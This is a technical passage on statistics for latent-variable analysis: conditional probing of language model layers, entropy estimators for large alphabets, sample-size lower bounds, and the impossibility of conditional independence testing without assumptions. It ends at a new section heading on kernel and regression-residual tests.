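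Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used V-information to study how language models encode linguistic properties at different layers. They wanted to know how much each layer adds to the model's initial word embedding, which represents a word without its context. They trained one linear probe on the embedding together with the layer, and another on the embedding with zeros in place of the layer. The difference between the two losses estimates the usable information in the layer beyond the embedding. The usual method instead compares a probe on the layer alone with a probe on the embedding alone. For ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embedding, they found the following values in bits:

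| Property | Usual method, layer 1 | Usual method, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer appears to have lost a fifth of the part-of-speech information when measured by the usual method. About half of that loss disappears in the conditional results, so that half was information already available from the embedding.

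If the property is Λ, the embedding is X1 and the layer is X2, conditional probing estimates a version of the stochastic redundancy error I(Λ;X2|X1). The estimate is a difference between two losses, which is not a bound because either loss may exceed its entropy by an unknown amount. The sentiment row shows a small effect of this kind: the first layer's conditional estimate is 0.17 and the usual method gives 0.18, although the true conditional value can never be below the usual method's. For a guaranteed upper bound, an analyst can use the held-out loss from X1 alone, since I(Λ;X2|X1) is never greater than H(Λ|X1).

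### Latents that pass trivially

A constant latent is perfectly redundant, and an almost constant one is nearly so. If Λ is 1 in one case out of a thousand and 0 otherwise, a predictor that doesn't use Xi has a log loss of only 0.011 bits.

The analyst should therefore compare the loss with H(Λ), the loss of the best predictor that has no input. The coin's median passes this check because its entropy is 1 bit and the bound is 0.077 bits, so the second batch accounts for at least 92% of the entropy. The rare latent fails because its entropy is smaller than any useful margin. The mediation error also reveals constant latents, but showing that this error is small is harder because no test of conditional independence works for every distribution.

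Even a high-entropy latent can be redundant for an uninteresting reason. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reanalysed probes that predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. On two datasets of statements comparing numbers, a classifier given only short sequences of characters and words reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores on these datasets are weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. A label that can be read from the wording still satisfies the redundancy condition, but Garg's comparison helps assess whether the latent is the concept the analyst had in mind.

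### Continuous latents

H(Λ|Xi) is generally infinite for a continuous latent, so it is not a usable error until Λ is rounded. A predictor can still output a probability density, but its average loss is then an upper bound on differential entropy, which can be negative and depends on the units of Λ. For example, measuring temperature in thousandths of a degree instead of degrees raises the differential entropy by 6.9 nats.

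After rounding, the error depends heavily on the step. Suppose a chunk of gas reveals the temperature with a normally distributed error of 0.01°C, and temperatures are spread evenly over a range much wider than any of the steps:

| Rounding step | H(Λ\|Xi) (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.03 |
| 0.1°C | 0.26 |
| 0.01°C | 2.1 |
| 0.001°C | 5.4 |

With a coarse step, the rounded value is uncertain only when the temperature is close to a boundary between two values. With a fine step, each tenfold reduction adds about 3.3 bits. Coarser rounding improves redundancy, but it also discards detail that may be needed for mediation, and a step wide enough to cover the whole range turns Λ into a constant. The analyst should fix the step before computing either error and use the same one for both. (Rounding the activations of a neural network raises further problems of its own.)

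### Dependent cases

The confidence margins assume that the held-out cases are independent. Successive frames of a video or readings from one instrument are not, so 10,000 of them may contain far less evidence than 10,000 independent observations. *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning* (Fan, Jiang and Sun, 2018) extends Hoeffding's result to Markov chains, in which each state depends on the past only through the previous state. The squared margin is multiplied by (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is 0 for independent cases and approaches 1 as dependence strengthens. If r is 0.9, the factor is 19 and the margin rises from 0.085 to 0.37 nats. To use this result, the analyst must know r or an upper limit on it.

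Dependence can also distort the average loss itself. If nearly identical frames appear in both the training and held-out data, a predictor can score well by recognizing them. Grouped splits prevent this by keeping related rows on the same side of the split. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a study of robot control models, used grouped splits in two of its three estimates of a redundancy score. All three estimates ranked five sets of demonstrations in the same order, but the scores differed in size. That difference matters for a bound on redundancy error, which depends on the size of the score.

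If the groups are independent and of equal size, the analyst can average the loss within each group and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the averages. For 10,000 rows from 100 videos, n is 100 and the margin is 0.85 nats. That is more than the entropy of a fair coin, so the bound could not show that a two-valued latent is even slightly redundant.

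## Spike trains and vocabularies: entropy when values outnumber samples

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical spikes. To measure the information in these spikes, neuroscientists cut a recording into short windows, divide each window into bins, and write 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one. A window of 30 bins becomes a binary word with 2^30 (about a billion) possible values. Most of these words never appear in any recording, so the plug-in estimate of their entropy is far too low. Estimating mediation error raises the same difficulty, because the error depends on the joint entropy of all the observables and the latent.

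In *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2004) first tested an estimator called NSB on a simulated neuron whose entropy they could calculate. The neuron fired at random, with an average of 0.26 spikes per millisecond, but never within 1.8 ms of its previous spike. They divided each 15 ms window into 30 bins of 0.5 ms and marked whether each bin contained a spike, which gives about a billion possible patterns, or "words". Because of the pause after each spike, at most about 100,000 of these words could occur, and the true entropy was 13.57 bits.

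A sample of N words contains at most N distinct words, so its plug-in entropy cannot exceed log N. For 100 words, this limit is 6.6 bits, less than half the true value. Even with extrapolation to infinite N, the plug-in estimate became reliable only at about 10,000 words, while NSB was correct to within its error bars from about 100.

Nemenman and colleagues then recorded a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly. A motor turned the fly outdoors, among bushes, through the same 10-second sequence of movements 196 times, which gave 196 responses for each moment. For short words, NSB agreed with the extrapolated plug-in estimate. For longer words they had no reliable estimate to compare with, so they checked whether the NSB estimate from 75 repeats matched the one from all 196. For entropies up to about 12 bits, the differences were about as large as the error bars predicted, even though the plug-in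 entropy of 75 words can't exceed 6.2 bits. This is good evidence that the estimate is stable but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because a bias that barely changed between 75 and 196 repeats would pass the same check.

### What repeated values reveal

In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. The physicist Shang-keng Ma used such coincidences to estimate entropy. If N samples come from K equally likely values, each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs matches with probability 1/K. We can therefore estimate K, and so the entropy log K, from the number of matches once N is somewhat larger than √K.

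When the values are not equally likely, a pair matches with probability Σp². The quantity −log Σp² is never greater than the entropy, but it can be much smaller. Suppose one value has probability ½ and a million others share the rest equally. The estimate from matching pairs is then 2 bits, but the true entropy is 11 bits. Better estimators have to account for the rare values.

The Chao–Shen estimator does this by estimating how much probability belongs to values that have not appeared. Strimmer, in *entropy.ChaoShen*, the documentation of an R function, traces it to two older ideas. One is Good's estimate of coverage, the total probability of the values in the sample. If f₁ values appear exactly once, the estimated coverage is C = 1 − f₁/N. The other is Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which divides each value's contribution by its probability of appearing at all. Together they give

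Ĥ = −Σ Cp̂ log(Cp̂) / [1 − (1 − Cp̂)^N].

For example, 100 draws from 100 equally likely values typically include 37 values that appear once and miss another 37. The estimated coverage is 0.63, almost exactly right. The true entropy is 4.61 nats. The plug-in estimate is about 4.04, the Miller–Madow correction raises it to 4.35, and Chao–Shen gives 4.67. But if every value in the sample appears only once, the estimated coverage is zero and the Chao–Shen formula has no finite value.

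NSB is a Bayesian estimator named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek. A common Bayesian approach uses a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds β imaginary observations of every possible value. Their paper *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* (2002) showed that this nearly fixes the entropy before any data arrive. With 1000 possible values, the entropy can be anywhere from 0 to 10 bits, but for any one β its standard deviation under the prior is at most about 0.61 bits. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proved that, in the worst case, a Dirichlet prior does no better than the plug-in estimator when there are many possible values.

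NSB instead averages over all values of β, with weights that make every entropy about equally likely before any data are seen. The data then change these weights, mainly through the number of coincidences, which is N minus the number of distinct values. With 100 samples, one coincidence gives an estimate of about 14.0 bits and two give 12.5 bits. In tests with 1000 possible values, the relative error fell to about 10% with 30 samples. However, NSB can still be much too low if the distribution has a longer tail of rare values than is typical under its prior.

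Valiant and Valiant avoid priors by using linear programming. They start with the sample's "fingerprint", which records how many values appeared once, how many twice, and so on. The program searches for a list of probabilities whose expected fingerprint is close to the sample's, and the entropy of that list is the estimate. The method doesn't have to match probabilities to particular values, because relabelling the values leaves the entropy unchanged.

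### Replacing the logarithm with a polynomial

The average of any estimate from n samples is a polynomial in the true probabilities. Since −p log p is not a polynomial, no entropy estimator is free of bias. Two papers independently show how to make the bias as small as possible: *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014) and *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014).

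For rare values, polynomial-approximation estimators replace −p log p with the polynomial that approximates it best. With n samples, every power of p up to n has an unbiased estimate, so the only remaining bias is the approximation error. For example, if a value appears c times, c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p². For common values, where −p log p is nearly straight over the likely range of error, these estimators use the plug-in estimate with a first-order correction.

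On an interval from 0 to b, a polynomial of degree L can approximate −p log p to within about b/L². The estimators treat a value as rare if its probability is below about (log k)/n, where k is the number of possible values, and use a polynomial of degree about log k for rare values. This gives an error of about 1/(n log k) for each value, or k/(n log k) in total. The plug-in bias is about k/(2n), so the polynomial reduces it by a factor of roughly log k. A much higher degree would reduce the bias further but add too much variance.

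Wu and Yang tested their estimator on four distributions over 100,000 values, where this recipe gave a polynomial of degree 18. With 1000 to 5000 samples, it was far more accurate than Miller–Madow and about as accurate as linear programming. Their method requires only the logarithm of k. Jiao and colleagues, whose version does not require k, describe the improvement as an increase in the effective sample size from n to n ln n, so a million samples are equivalent to about 14 million.

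Several newer estimators also target small samples. In tests with 1000 equally likely values and with other distributions, *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) found that its new estimator, Chao–Shen and linear programming were all much more accurate than Miller–Madow when values outnumbered samples. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) reports a method that underestimates entropy in small samples but has a smaller error than the estimator by Jiao and colleagues once the sample is large enough. *SENECA* (2026) estimates the total probability of unseen values and had low errors with 10 or 20 samples and up to five times as many values. These tests cover particular families of distributions, and none of the new methods can avoid the worst-case limit.

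### Why every estimator needs about k/log k samples

Wu and Yang measured an estimator by its mean squared error on the worst distribution over k values. If n is at least some constant times k/log k, the best possible estimator achieves

(k/(n log k))² + (log k)²/n,

up to constant factors. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With fewer samples, the worst-case error of every estimator stays above a fixed constant. To estimate entropy to within a small error ε with high probability therefore takes about

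max[ k/(ε log k), (log k)²/ε² ] samples.

The plug-in estimator correspondingly requires max[ k/ε, (log k)²/ε² ] samples. It matches the best rate only when n is at least about k²/(log k)², where variance dominates bias. An earlier guarantee for linear programming requires k/(ε² log k) samples. Valiant and Valiant also have an estimator that needs only k/(ε log k), but their proof covers only errors larger than k^(−0.03), which is 0.62 nats for ten million values.

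A small example shows why no estimator can do better. Consider two distributions over ten million values:

- In the first, half the values never occur, and each of the others has probability 2/k.
- In the second, 80% of the values have probability 0.5/k and 20% have probability 3/k.

Both distributions have the same average probability and the same average squared probability, so they produce the same expected number of matching pairs. Their entropies differ by 0.31 nats. With 50,000 samples, each gives about 250 matching pairs, and the first gives 0.8 matching triples on average while the second gives 1.1. The two are hard to tell apart from the samples, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.15 nats for one of them in a large share of cases.

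More samples would eventually reveal the difference through matching triples, unless the two distributions also agree on the average cube, the average fourth power and so on. Wu and Yang construct random families that agree on about log k of these averages, called moments. The counts from the two families are then almost indistinguishable when n is about k/log k, but their entropies still differ by a constant. The largest possible entropy difference between such families is closely related to the error of the best polynomial approximation to the logarithm. Polynomials therefore give both the best estimator and the proof that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

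The worst case may be too pessimistic for a particular dataset. For example, an analyst who knows that all possible values are equally likely can estimate how many there are from repeated values in only somewhat more than √k samples. But that knowledge must come from outside the data, because small samples cannot distinguish the two distributions above.

### Mediation error as four entropies

Recall that the mediation error is the sum of H(X1,Λ) and H(X2,Λ), minus H(X1,X2,Λ) and H(Λ). Suppose each observable has 1000 values and the latent has 10. Each observable paired with the latent has 10,000 possible combinations, but all three variables together have ten million. For an error of 0.1 nats in the joint entropy, leaving aside the unknown constants, the formulas give:

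| Requirement | Samples |
|---|---|
| Bias of the best estimator, k/(ε log k) | 6.2 million |
| Bias of the plug-in estimator, k/ε | 100 million |
| Variance of either, (log k)²/ε² | 26,000 |

The other three entropies need only about 10,000 samples each. This means that the lower limit for entropy also applies to mediation error. If someone could estimate the mediation error with far fewer than 6 million samples, they could combine it with the three easy entropies to obtain the joint entropy, which Wu and Yang proved impossible in the worst case. (Testing whether the mediation error is zero is a different problem and can take fewer samples.)

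An entropy estimate can also be fairly accurate and still be useless for mediation. If all ten million combinations are equally likely, the joint entropy is 16.1 nats and the mediation error is zero. A 10% error in the joint entropy would be 1.6 nats, which is larger than any mediation error worth reporting. Nemenman and colleagues warn that when information is a small difference between large entropies, methods that estimate it directly have an advantage over NSB. This was not a problem for the fly, because the information was about half the total entropy, but a good mediator makes the difference small by definition. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) is therefore more relevant than most comparisons, because it tests 18 entropy estimators on conditional mutual information as well as on entropy.

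An analyst can get a confidence bound from the plug-in estimator, but not from the minimax results, whose constants are unspecified. For a variable with m values, the average plug-in estimate from N samples falls below the true entropy by between 0 and ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) nats. *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions* (Antos and Kontoyiannis, 2001) shows that the estimate differs from its average by more than t nats with probability at most 2 exp(−Nt²/(2(ln N)²)), however many values the variable can take.

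Now let X1, X2 and Λ have a, b and k values. Applying these facts to all four entropies gives, with 95% confidence,

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ plug-in estimate + ln(1 + (ak − 1)/N) + ln(1 + (bk − 1)/N) + 4t,

where t = ln N × √(10.15/N). The joint entropy needs no allowance for bias because underestimating it can only make the mediation error look larger. If all ten million combinations are equally likely, the typical results are:

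| Rows | Plug-in mediation error (nats) | 95% upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| 10 million | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The true error is zero, so a hundred million independent rows are enough to certify that it is small, but one million are not. The bound does not include the number of joint combinations. If a small fraction of those combinations has most of the probability, the plug-in estimate has less bias and far fewer rows may be enough.

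### Divergence between two unknown distributions

An analyst might also want to compare real data with samples from a simulation. The natural measure is the KL divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of the data and Q that of the simulation. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) proved in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that no estimator has a finite worst-case squared error, however many samples it uses, even when there are only two possible values.

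The reason is that Q can give a tiny probability to a value that is common under P. Let P be a fair coin, and let Q land heads with probability either one in a million or one in a trillion. The divergence is 6.2 nats in the first case and 13.1 in the second. But in both cases, 1000 flips from Q will almost certainly all be tails. The difference between the two divergences grows without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero.

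The problem becomes manageable if P/Q never exceeds a known limit f. Bu and colleagues found that the best estimator then needs many more than k/log k samples from P and many more than kf/log k from Q. The sample from P must also be much larger than (log f)², and their theorem assumes that f is at least (log k)². For k = 1000 values and f = 100, k/log k is about 145 and kf/log k is about 14,500, so most of the samples must come from the simulation.

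Mediation error is also a KL divergence, but it does not need this extra assumption. Its second distribution comes from multiplying the first distribution's conditionals, P(X1|Λ) and P(X2|Λ). A combination of values can have a very large probability ratio only if the individual values are rare, which limits its contribution to the error. For observables with 1000 values, the mediation error cannot exceed ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

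### When there is no limit on the number of values

That protection disappears if the observables can take infinitely many values. Antos and Kontoyiannis proved that the plug-in entropy still converges to the true entropy for every discrete distribution, and that plug-in mutual information converges too if the joint entropy is finite. But for any estimator of either quantity, and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the estimator converges more slowly.

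Their proof puts the uncertainty in groups of values so rare that the sample usually misses them. A version for mediation uses two observables that are both constant except in one row in a million, where each is a string of a million random bits. With a constant latent, the mediation error is the average information the observables share, which is about 1 bit if the two strings are always identical and almost zero if they are independent. A sample of 10,000 rows has a 99% chance of containing no strings.

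In this example the number of values is finite but far too large for the upper bound above to be useful. The same is true of raw image patches and sequences of 1000 coin flips. To certify that their mediation error is small, an analyst needs an assumption about the distribution, such as the coin model that made the number of heads a lossless summary.

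## Why no test of conditional independence works for every distribution

Estimating the mediation error requires many samples when the observables have many values. An analyst who only wants to know whether the error is zero can use a conditional independence test, which uses a sample to either reject or not reject the hypothesis that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The test's level is the highest probability that it rejects the hypothesis when the hypothesis is true, usually 5%. Its power against a particular dependent distribution is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when the data come from that distribution.

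When there is no latent to condition on, good tests of independence exist for any distribution. If X1 and X2 are independent, shuffling the X2 column does not change the distribution of the dataset, so the analyst can compare the association in the real data with that in many shuffled copies. This keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level at every sample size. Testing independence given Λ this way would require shuffling X2 among rows with the same value of Λ, which is impossible when Λ is real-valued because no two rows share a value.

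Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence works for every distribution. Consider all distributions in which X1, X2 and Λ have a joint probability density. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution where X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, it also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution where they are dependent given Λ. The theorem holds for every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. A test that keeps its false positive rate to 5% across all these distributions is therefore no more likely to detect dependence than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

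### Hiding an observable in the digits of the latent

The proof assumes that a 5% test rejects more than 5% of the time under some dependent distribution Q. It then constructs a conditionally independent distribution P under which the test rejects about as often as it does under Q.

Suppose a row drawn from Q has Λ = 0.427183... and X1 = 0.905112.... Keep six digits of each, and write the digits of X1 after those of Λ:

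Λ′ = 0.427183905112.

The new latent Λ′ is within a millionth of the old one, but it encodes X1 to six places. Λ′ therefore determines the rounded X1, so the rounded X1 cannot depend on X2 given Λ′. Adding a little independent noise beyond the digits in use gives the new distribution P a density.

Every number in a sample from P is then within about a millionth of the matching number in a sample from Q, and using more digits makes the match as close as we like. If such small changes rarely affect the test's decision, the test also rejects more than 5% of the time under P, which contradicts its level. The harder part of the proof covers tests that depend on remote digits. Shah and Peters consider many possible encodings that barely overlap, and show that any given test fails on at least one of them.

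*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) gives a simpler construction for variables between 0 and 1. It divides each variable's range into, say, 100 equal intervals, then divides each interval of Λ into 10,000 smaller ones, one for every combination of an X1 interval and an X2 interval. In each row, it moves Λ within its original interval to the small interval that matches the row's X1 and X2 intervals, and redraws X1 and X2 independently at random within their own intervals. Λ now determines both intervals, and the positions of X1 and X2 within them are independent noise, so mediation is perfect even though no value has moved by more than 0.01.

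The dependence in Q can still be large. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Shah and Peters found a dependent distribution whose total variation distance from every conditionally independent one is at least 1/24. The mediation error can likewise be large under Q and zero under P, because moving the data very slightly can change the error completely.

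### Real-valued latents and rounding

A real-valued Λ can mediate perfectly through digits that no finite sample resolves. Suppose its first digits give the temperature of a gas to six decimal places, and its later digits encode a rounded description of every molecule in the first chunk. Every thermometer would give the same reading for Λ as for the temperature, but Λ would mediate at the rounded description's level of detail even if the temperature did not.

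The problem can also arise by accident. Suppose an analyst uses the average energy of the molecules in the first chunk as Λ and computes it to unlimited precision. If no two states of the chunk have the same average, then Λ determines X1, so the mediation error is exactly zero regardless of the physics of heat.

Measuring redundancy already requires rounding a continuous latent. The rounded latent has finitely many values, so the theorem no longer applies to it. But rounding can also create a real mediation error. In the earlier example, each chunk revealed the temperature with a normally distributed error of 0.01°C. If the chunks are independent given the exact temperature, the errors for the rounded temperature are approximately:

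| Rounding step | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.03 | 4.1 |
| 0.1°C | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 0.01°C | 2.1 | 0.004 |

With a coarse rounding step, the temperature still varies a lot within each rounded value, and both chunks reflect that variation. None of these step sizes makes both errors small.

Storing Λ on a computer also limits it to finitely many values, but this doesn't help in practice because a 64-bit number can take up to 2^64 values, far too many for repeats to occur in any ordinary dataset.

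### A weaker guarantee

Many practical tests have only pointwise asymptotic level, which is weaker than what the theorem requires. This means that under each conditionally independent distribution, the rejection rate eventually settles at 5% or below as the sample grows. The sample size this takes may differ between distributions and has no upper limit. The t-test for whether a mean is zero has this kind of guarantee. For every distribution with finite variance, it eventually keeps its level if the mean is zero and rejects if it is not.

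Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that conditional independence is harder to test than a zero mean. For every test with a pointwise level of 5%, some dependent distribution keeps the power as close to 5% as we like, however large the sample grows. This holds even if the dependent distributions must have perfectly smooth densities. Two earlier papers had claimed to have tests that would eventually detect any dependence, but Sutherland reports that their proofs were wrong.

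Unlike a test with uniform level, however, a pointwise test can have some power against every alternative. Sutherland's test uses a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, that is zero only under conditional independence. The analyst chooses a threshold δ, estimates Δ from the data, and rejects with a probability that approaches

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ).

As the sample grows, this test's chance of detecting dependence at the 5% level approaches 100% if Δ is above the threshold and 52.5% if Δ is half the threshold. But we cannot tell from the data whether the sample is large enough for these limits to apply, so the result guarantees nothing about a particular dataset.

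### A shared code that no sample reveals

If Λ has finitely many values, an analyst can split the rows by value and run an ordinary independence test within each group, even if the observables are continuous. Sutherland shows that such a test can keep its level at every sample size and, with probability 1, make only finitely many mistakes as the sample grows. Neykov and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when X1 and X2 are discrete and only Λ is continuous.

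With a finite latent, the data can thus refute mediation and place a lower bound on the mediation error. Sorting each observable into a few bins cannot increase I(X1;X2|Λ), so a lower confidence limit for the binned observables is also valid for the original ones.

An upper limit is another matter. Let Λ be constant, and let X1 and X2 be numbers between 0 and 1. Cut this range into 2^k equal cells and group neighbouring cells into pairs. In each pair, flip a coin to decide which cell has the label 0 and which has the label 1. Now compare two distributions:

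- In the first, X1 and X2 are independent and uniform.
- In the second, X1 is uniform, and X2 is uniform over the cells with the same label as X1's cell.

The mediation error is zero in the first case and 1 bit in the second, where knowing X1 rules out half the possible values of X2. An analyst who does not know the labels cannot detect this difference. For any dataset of n rows in which no pair of cells contains more than one observation, the second distribution gives the dataset 2^n times the probability density of the first if the labels match in every row, and zero otherwise. The labels match in every row for a fraction 2^(−n) of the possible labellings, so the two distributions give the dataset the same density when averaged over labellings.

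Repeats are unlikely until n approaches 2^(k/2), as in the birthday problem. For k = 40, that is about a million rows, and a sample of 10,000 rows has about a 0.005% chance of containing a repeat.

The code stays hidden even with many more rows. If two rows share a pair of cells for X1, we learn how the labels of their X2 cells should be related. We can check this only if the rows form a closed chain, either because the two rows also share a pair for X2 or because other rows connect their X2 cells. With k = 40, even five billion rows have only about a 1% chance of containing such a chain. This agrees with a general result. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) proved in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* that detecting a fixed amount of mutual information between two variables with d values each takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d.

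Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because for any sample size there is a finer code. The hidden dependence can also be larger, reaching b bits with groups of 2^b cells and 2^b labels. Since b can be arbitrarily large, a procedure that gives a valid 95% upper bound on the mediation error for every distribution must return an infinite bound at least 95% of the time when the observables really are independent.

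This is the reverse of the situation for redundancy, where only the lower bound needs repeated values or an assumption.

If Λ is continuous, sampled data can't give a positive lower bound or a useful upper bound on the mediation error that holds for every distribution. The Shah–Peters theorem rules out the lower bound. To see why the upper bound fails, suppose Λ is divided into cells, and a code determines in which cells two fair coin flips, X1 and X2, match and in which they differ. The flips share 1 bit given Λ, but they look independent until several rows fall in the same cell.

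| Latent | Observables | Can data show that the error is above zero? | Can data show that the error is small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Yes | Yes, with enough rows |
| Finite | Continuous | Yes | No |
| Continuous | Finite or continuous | No | No |

### The price with finitely many values

If all three variables have finitely many values, repeats eventually expose any dependence. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many rows this takes. Their test distinguishes conditional independence from a total variation distance of at least ε from every conditionally independent distribution, and it is right at least two-thirds of the time. (Repeating it on fresh samples and taking a majority vote raises this figure.) For two binary observables and a latent with m values, the best possible test needs

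max[ √m/ε², min( m^(7/8)/ε, m^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) ] samples,

up to a constant factor.

For a latent with 1000 values and a distance of 0.1, √m/ε² is about 3200. The two terms inside the minimum are about 4200 and 5200, so the requirement is about 4200 samples times the unknown constant. Learning the whole distribution would take many more samples, about the number of possible combinations divided by ε², according to *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024). There are 4000 combinations here, so that is 400,000 samples, again up to a constant.

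The test needs fewer rows because it doesn't have to determine whether the observables are independent at each individual value of Λ. For a given value, let p00, p01, p10 and p11 be the probabilities of the four outcomes. The observables are independent at that value when p00 p11 − p01 p10 is zero. The square of this expression has an unbiased estimate whenever the value appears in at least four rows. With 4200 rows drawn uniformly at random over 1000 values, about 60% of the values appear that often. Each estimate is very noisy, but a weighted sum of hundreds of them can reveal dependence that no single estimate shows.

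Total variation distance constrains mediation error only loosely. Canonne and colleagues show that a distance of at least ε implies a mediation error of at least 2ε² nats, which is 0.02 nats for a distance of 0.1. But when the distance is below 0.1, the error can be around 0.1 × ln 40, or 0.4 nats, up to a constant. A dataset that passes the test may therefore have a mediation error too large for a useful bound on H(Λ′|Λ).

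Seyfried and colleagues avoid this translation by testing whether the mediation error is zero or at least ε nats. For observables with 1000 values and a latent with 10, their upper bound for testing at 0.1 nats is about 56,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Estimating the joint entropy to within 0.1 nats takes about 6.2 million samples.

### Approximate latents need a tolerant test

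The saving depends on comparing an error of at least ε with an error of exactly zero. If the true error is 0.03 nats and ε is 0.1, the test may accept or reject independence. If it accepts, the result is still useful, because the test would probably have rejected if the error were above 0.1. If it rejects, the analyst knows only that the error is not zero, which is true of almost every real latent.

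A tolerant test instead distinguishes an error below one threshold, ε₁, from an error above a higher one, ε₂. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calculated the cost of tolerance for a simpler problem, where the analyst compares an unknown distribution over m values with a known one. Measured in total variation distance, the number of samples is about

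√m/ε₂² + (m/log m) × max[ ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)² ],

up to constants and a factor of log m. For ten million values and ε₂ = 0.1, this gives:

| Tolerated distance ε₁ | Samples (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 16 |

A very small tolerance requires almost no extra samples, but accepting anything up to half of ε₂ multiplies the number of samples needed by about 50. The test then needs more samples than there are possible values.

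The theorem does not cover conditional independence, but a simple argument suggests that tolerant tests of it also need many samples. An analyst with a tolerant test for every pair of nearby thresholds could estimate the mediation error by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie. Finding the error to within 0.1 nats would take only a few such tests, and they could all use the same data. If every test needed few samples, estimation would too, which would contradict Wu and Yang's lower limit. At least some tolerant tests must therefore need nearly as many samples as estimation.

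### What smoothness restores

The constructions that hide an observable in the digits of Λ work because a tiny change in Λ can completely change the distribution of the observables. Neykov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for some constant L,

Σ |P(xi|λ) − P(xi|λ′)| ≤ L |λ − λ′|

for each observable, with an integral in place of the sum if the observable is continuous. They make a similar assumption about the pair (X1, X2) when the two are dependent. Their test divides the range of Λ into bins, measures the dependence within each bin using the same kind of statistic as Canonne and colleagues, and adds up the results. Smoothness ensures that variation in Λ within a narrow bin creates little dependence of its own.

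If the observables have a fixed, finite number of values, the smallest total variation distance that the best test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of rows. Leaving out the constant, this distance is 0.025 for 10,000 rows and 0.004 for a million. For continuous observables the rate is n^(−2s/(5s+2)), where s measures how smooth their joint density is. When s = 1, the distances are 0.072 and 0.019. Halving the detectable distance takes 5.7 times as many rows in the discrete case and 11.3 times as many in the continuous case with s = 1.

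The data cannot confirm that the smoothness assumption holds, because for any smooth distribution Q, the Shah–Peters construction gives a distribution P that is not smooth but produces almost identical samples. L therefore has to come from knowledge of how the observables arise.

Redundancy also tends to make L large. If a chunk of gas determines the temperature to within 0.01°C, the distribution of its molecules must change almost completely over a few hundredths of a degree. For normally distributed errors and temperatures that span 100°C, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, L is about 8000. The bins would have to be narrower than 0.01°C, so a million rows would be split among more than 10,000 bins, with fewer than 100 rows in each on average.

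*Nearly Minimax Optimal Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Wasserman and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker condition based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose X1 is the reading of a perfect thermometer. The reading is always 20.00 at 20.00°C and always 20.01 at 20.01°C, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of X1 is as large as possible, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 and the smoothness condition holds.

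They also measure dependence by Wasserstein distance, which the shared code barely affects. Moving each X2 by at most the width of one cell turns the coded distribution into the independent one, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most 2^(−k), but the mediation error is still 1 bit. Such a test can support the claim that no dependence remains at a scale that matters, but it gives no upper bound on the mediation error in bits.

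Smoothness is one of several assumptions that make testing possible. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) replaces it with monotonicity, which may suit a latent such as temperature, where more heat means faster molecules. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) also lists the assumptions of a parametric model and of a known or accurately estimated distribution of one observable given Λ. Shah and Peters proposed the generalised covariance measure, a test that relies on regressions predicting each observable well from Λ. Most of these methods need an accurate model of how an observable varies with the latent. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) attributes the errors of a widely used kernel test solely to having to estimate that relationship from the data.

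## Kernel and regression-residual tests of mediation

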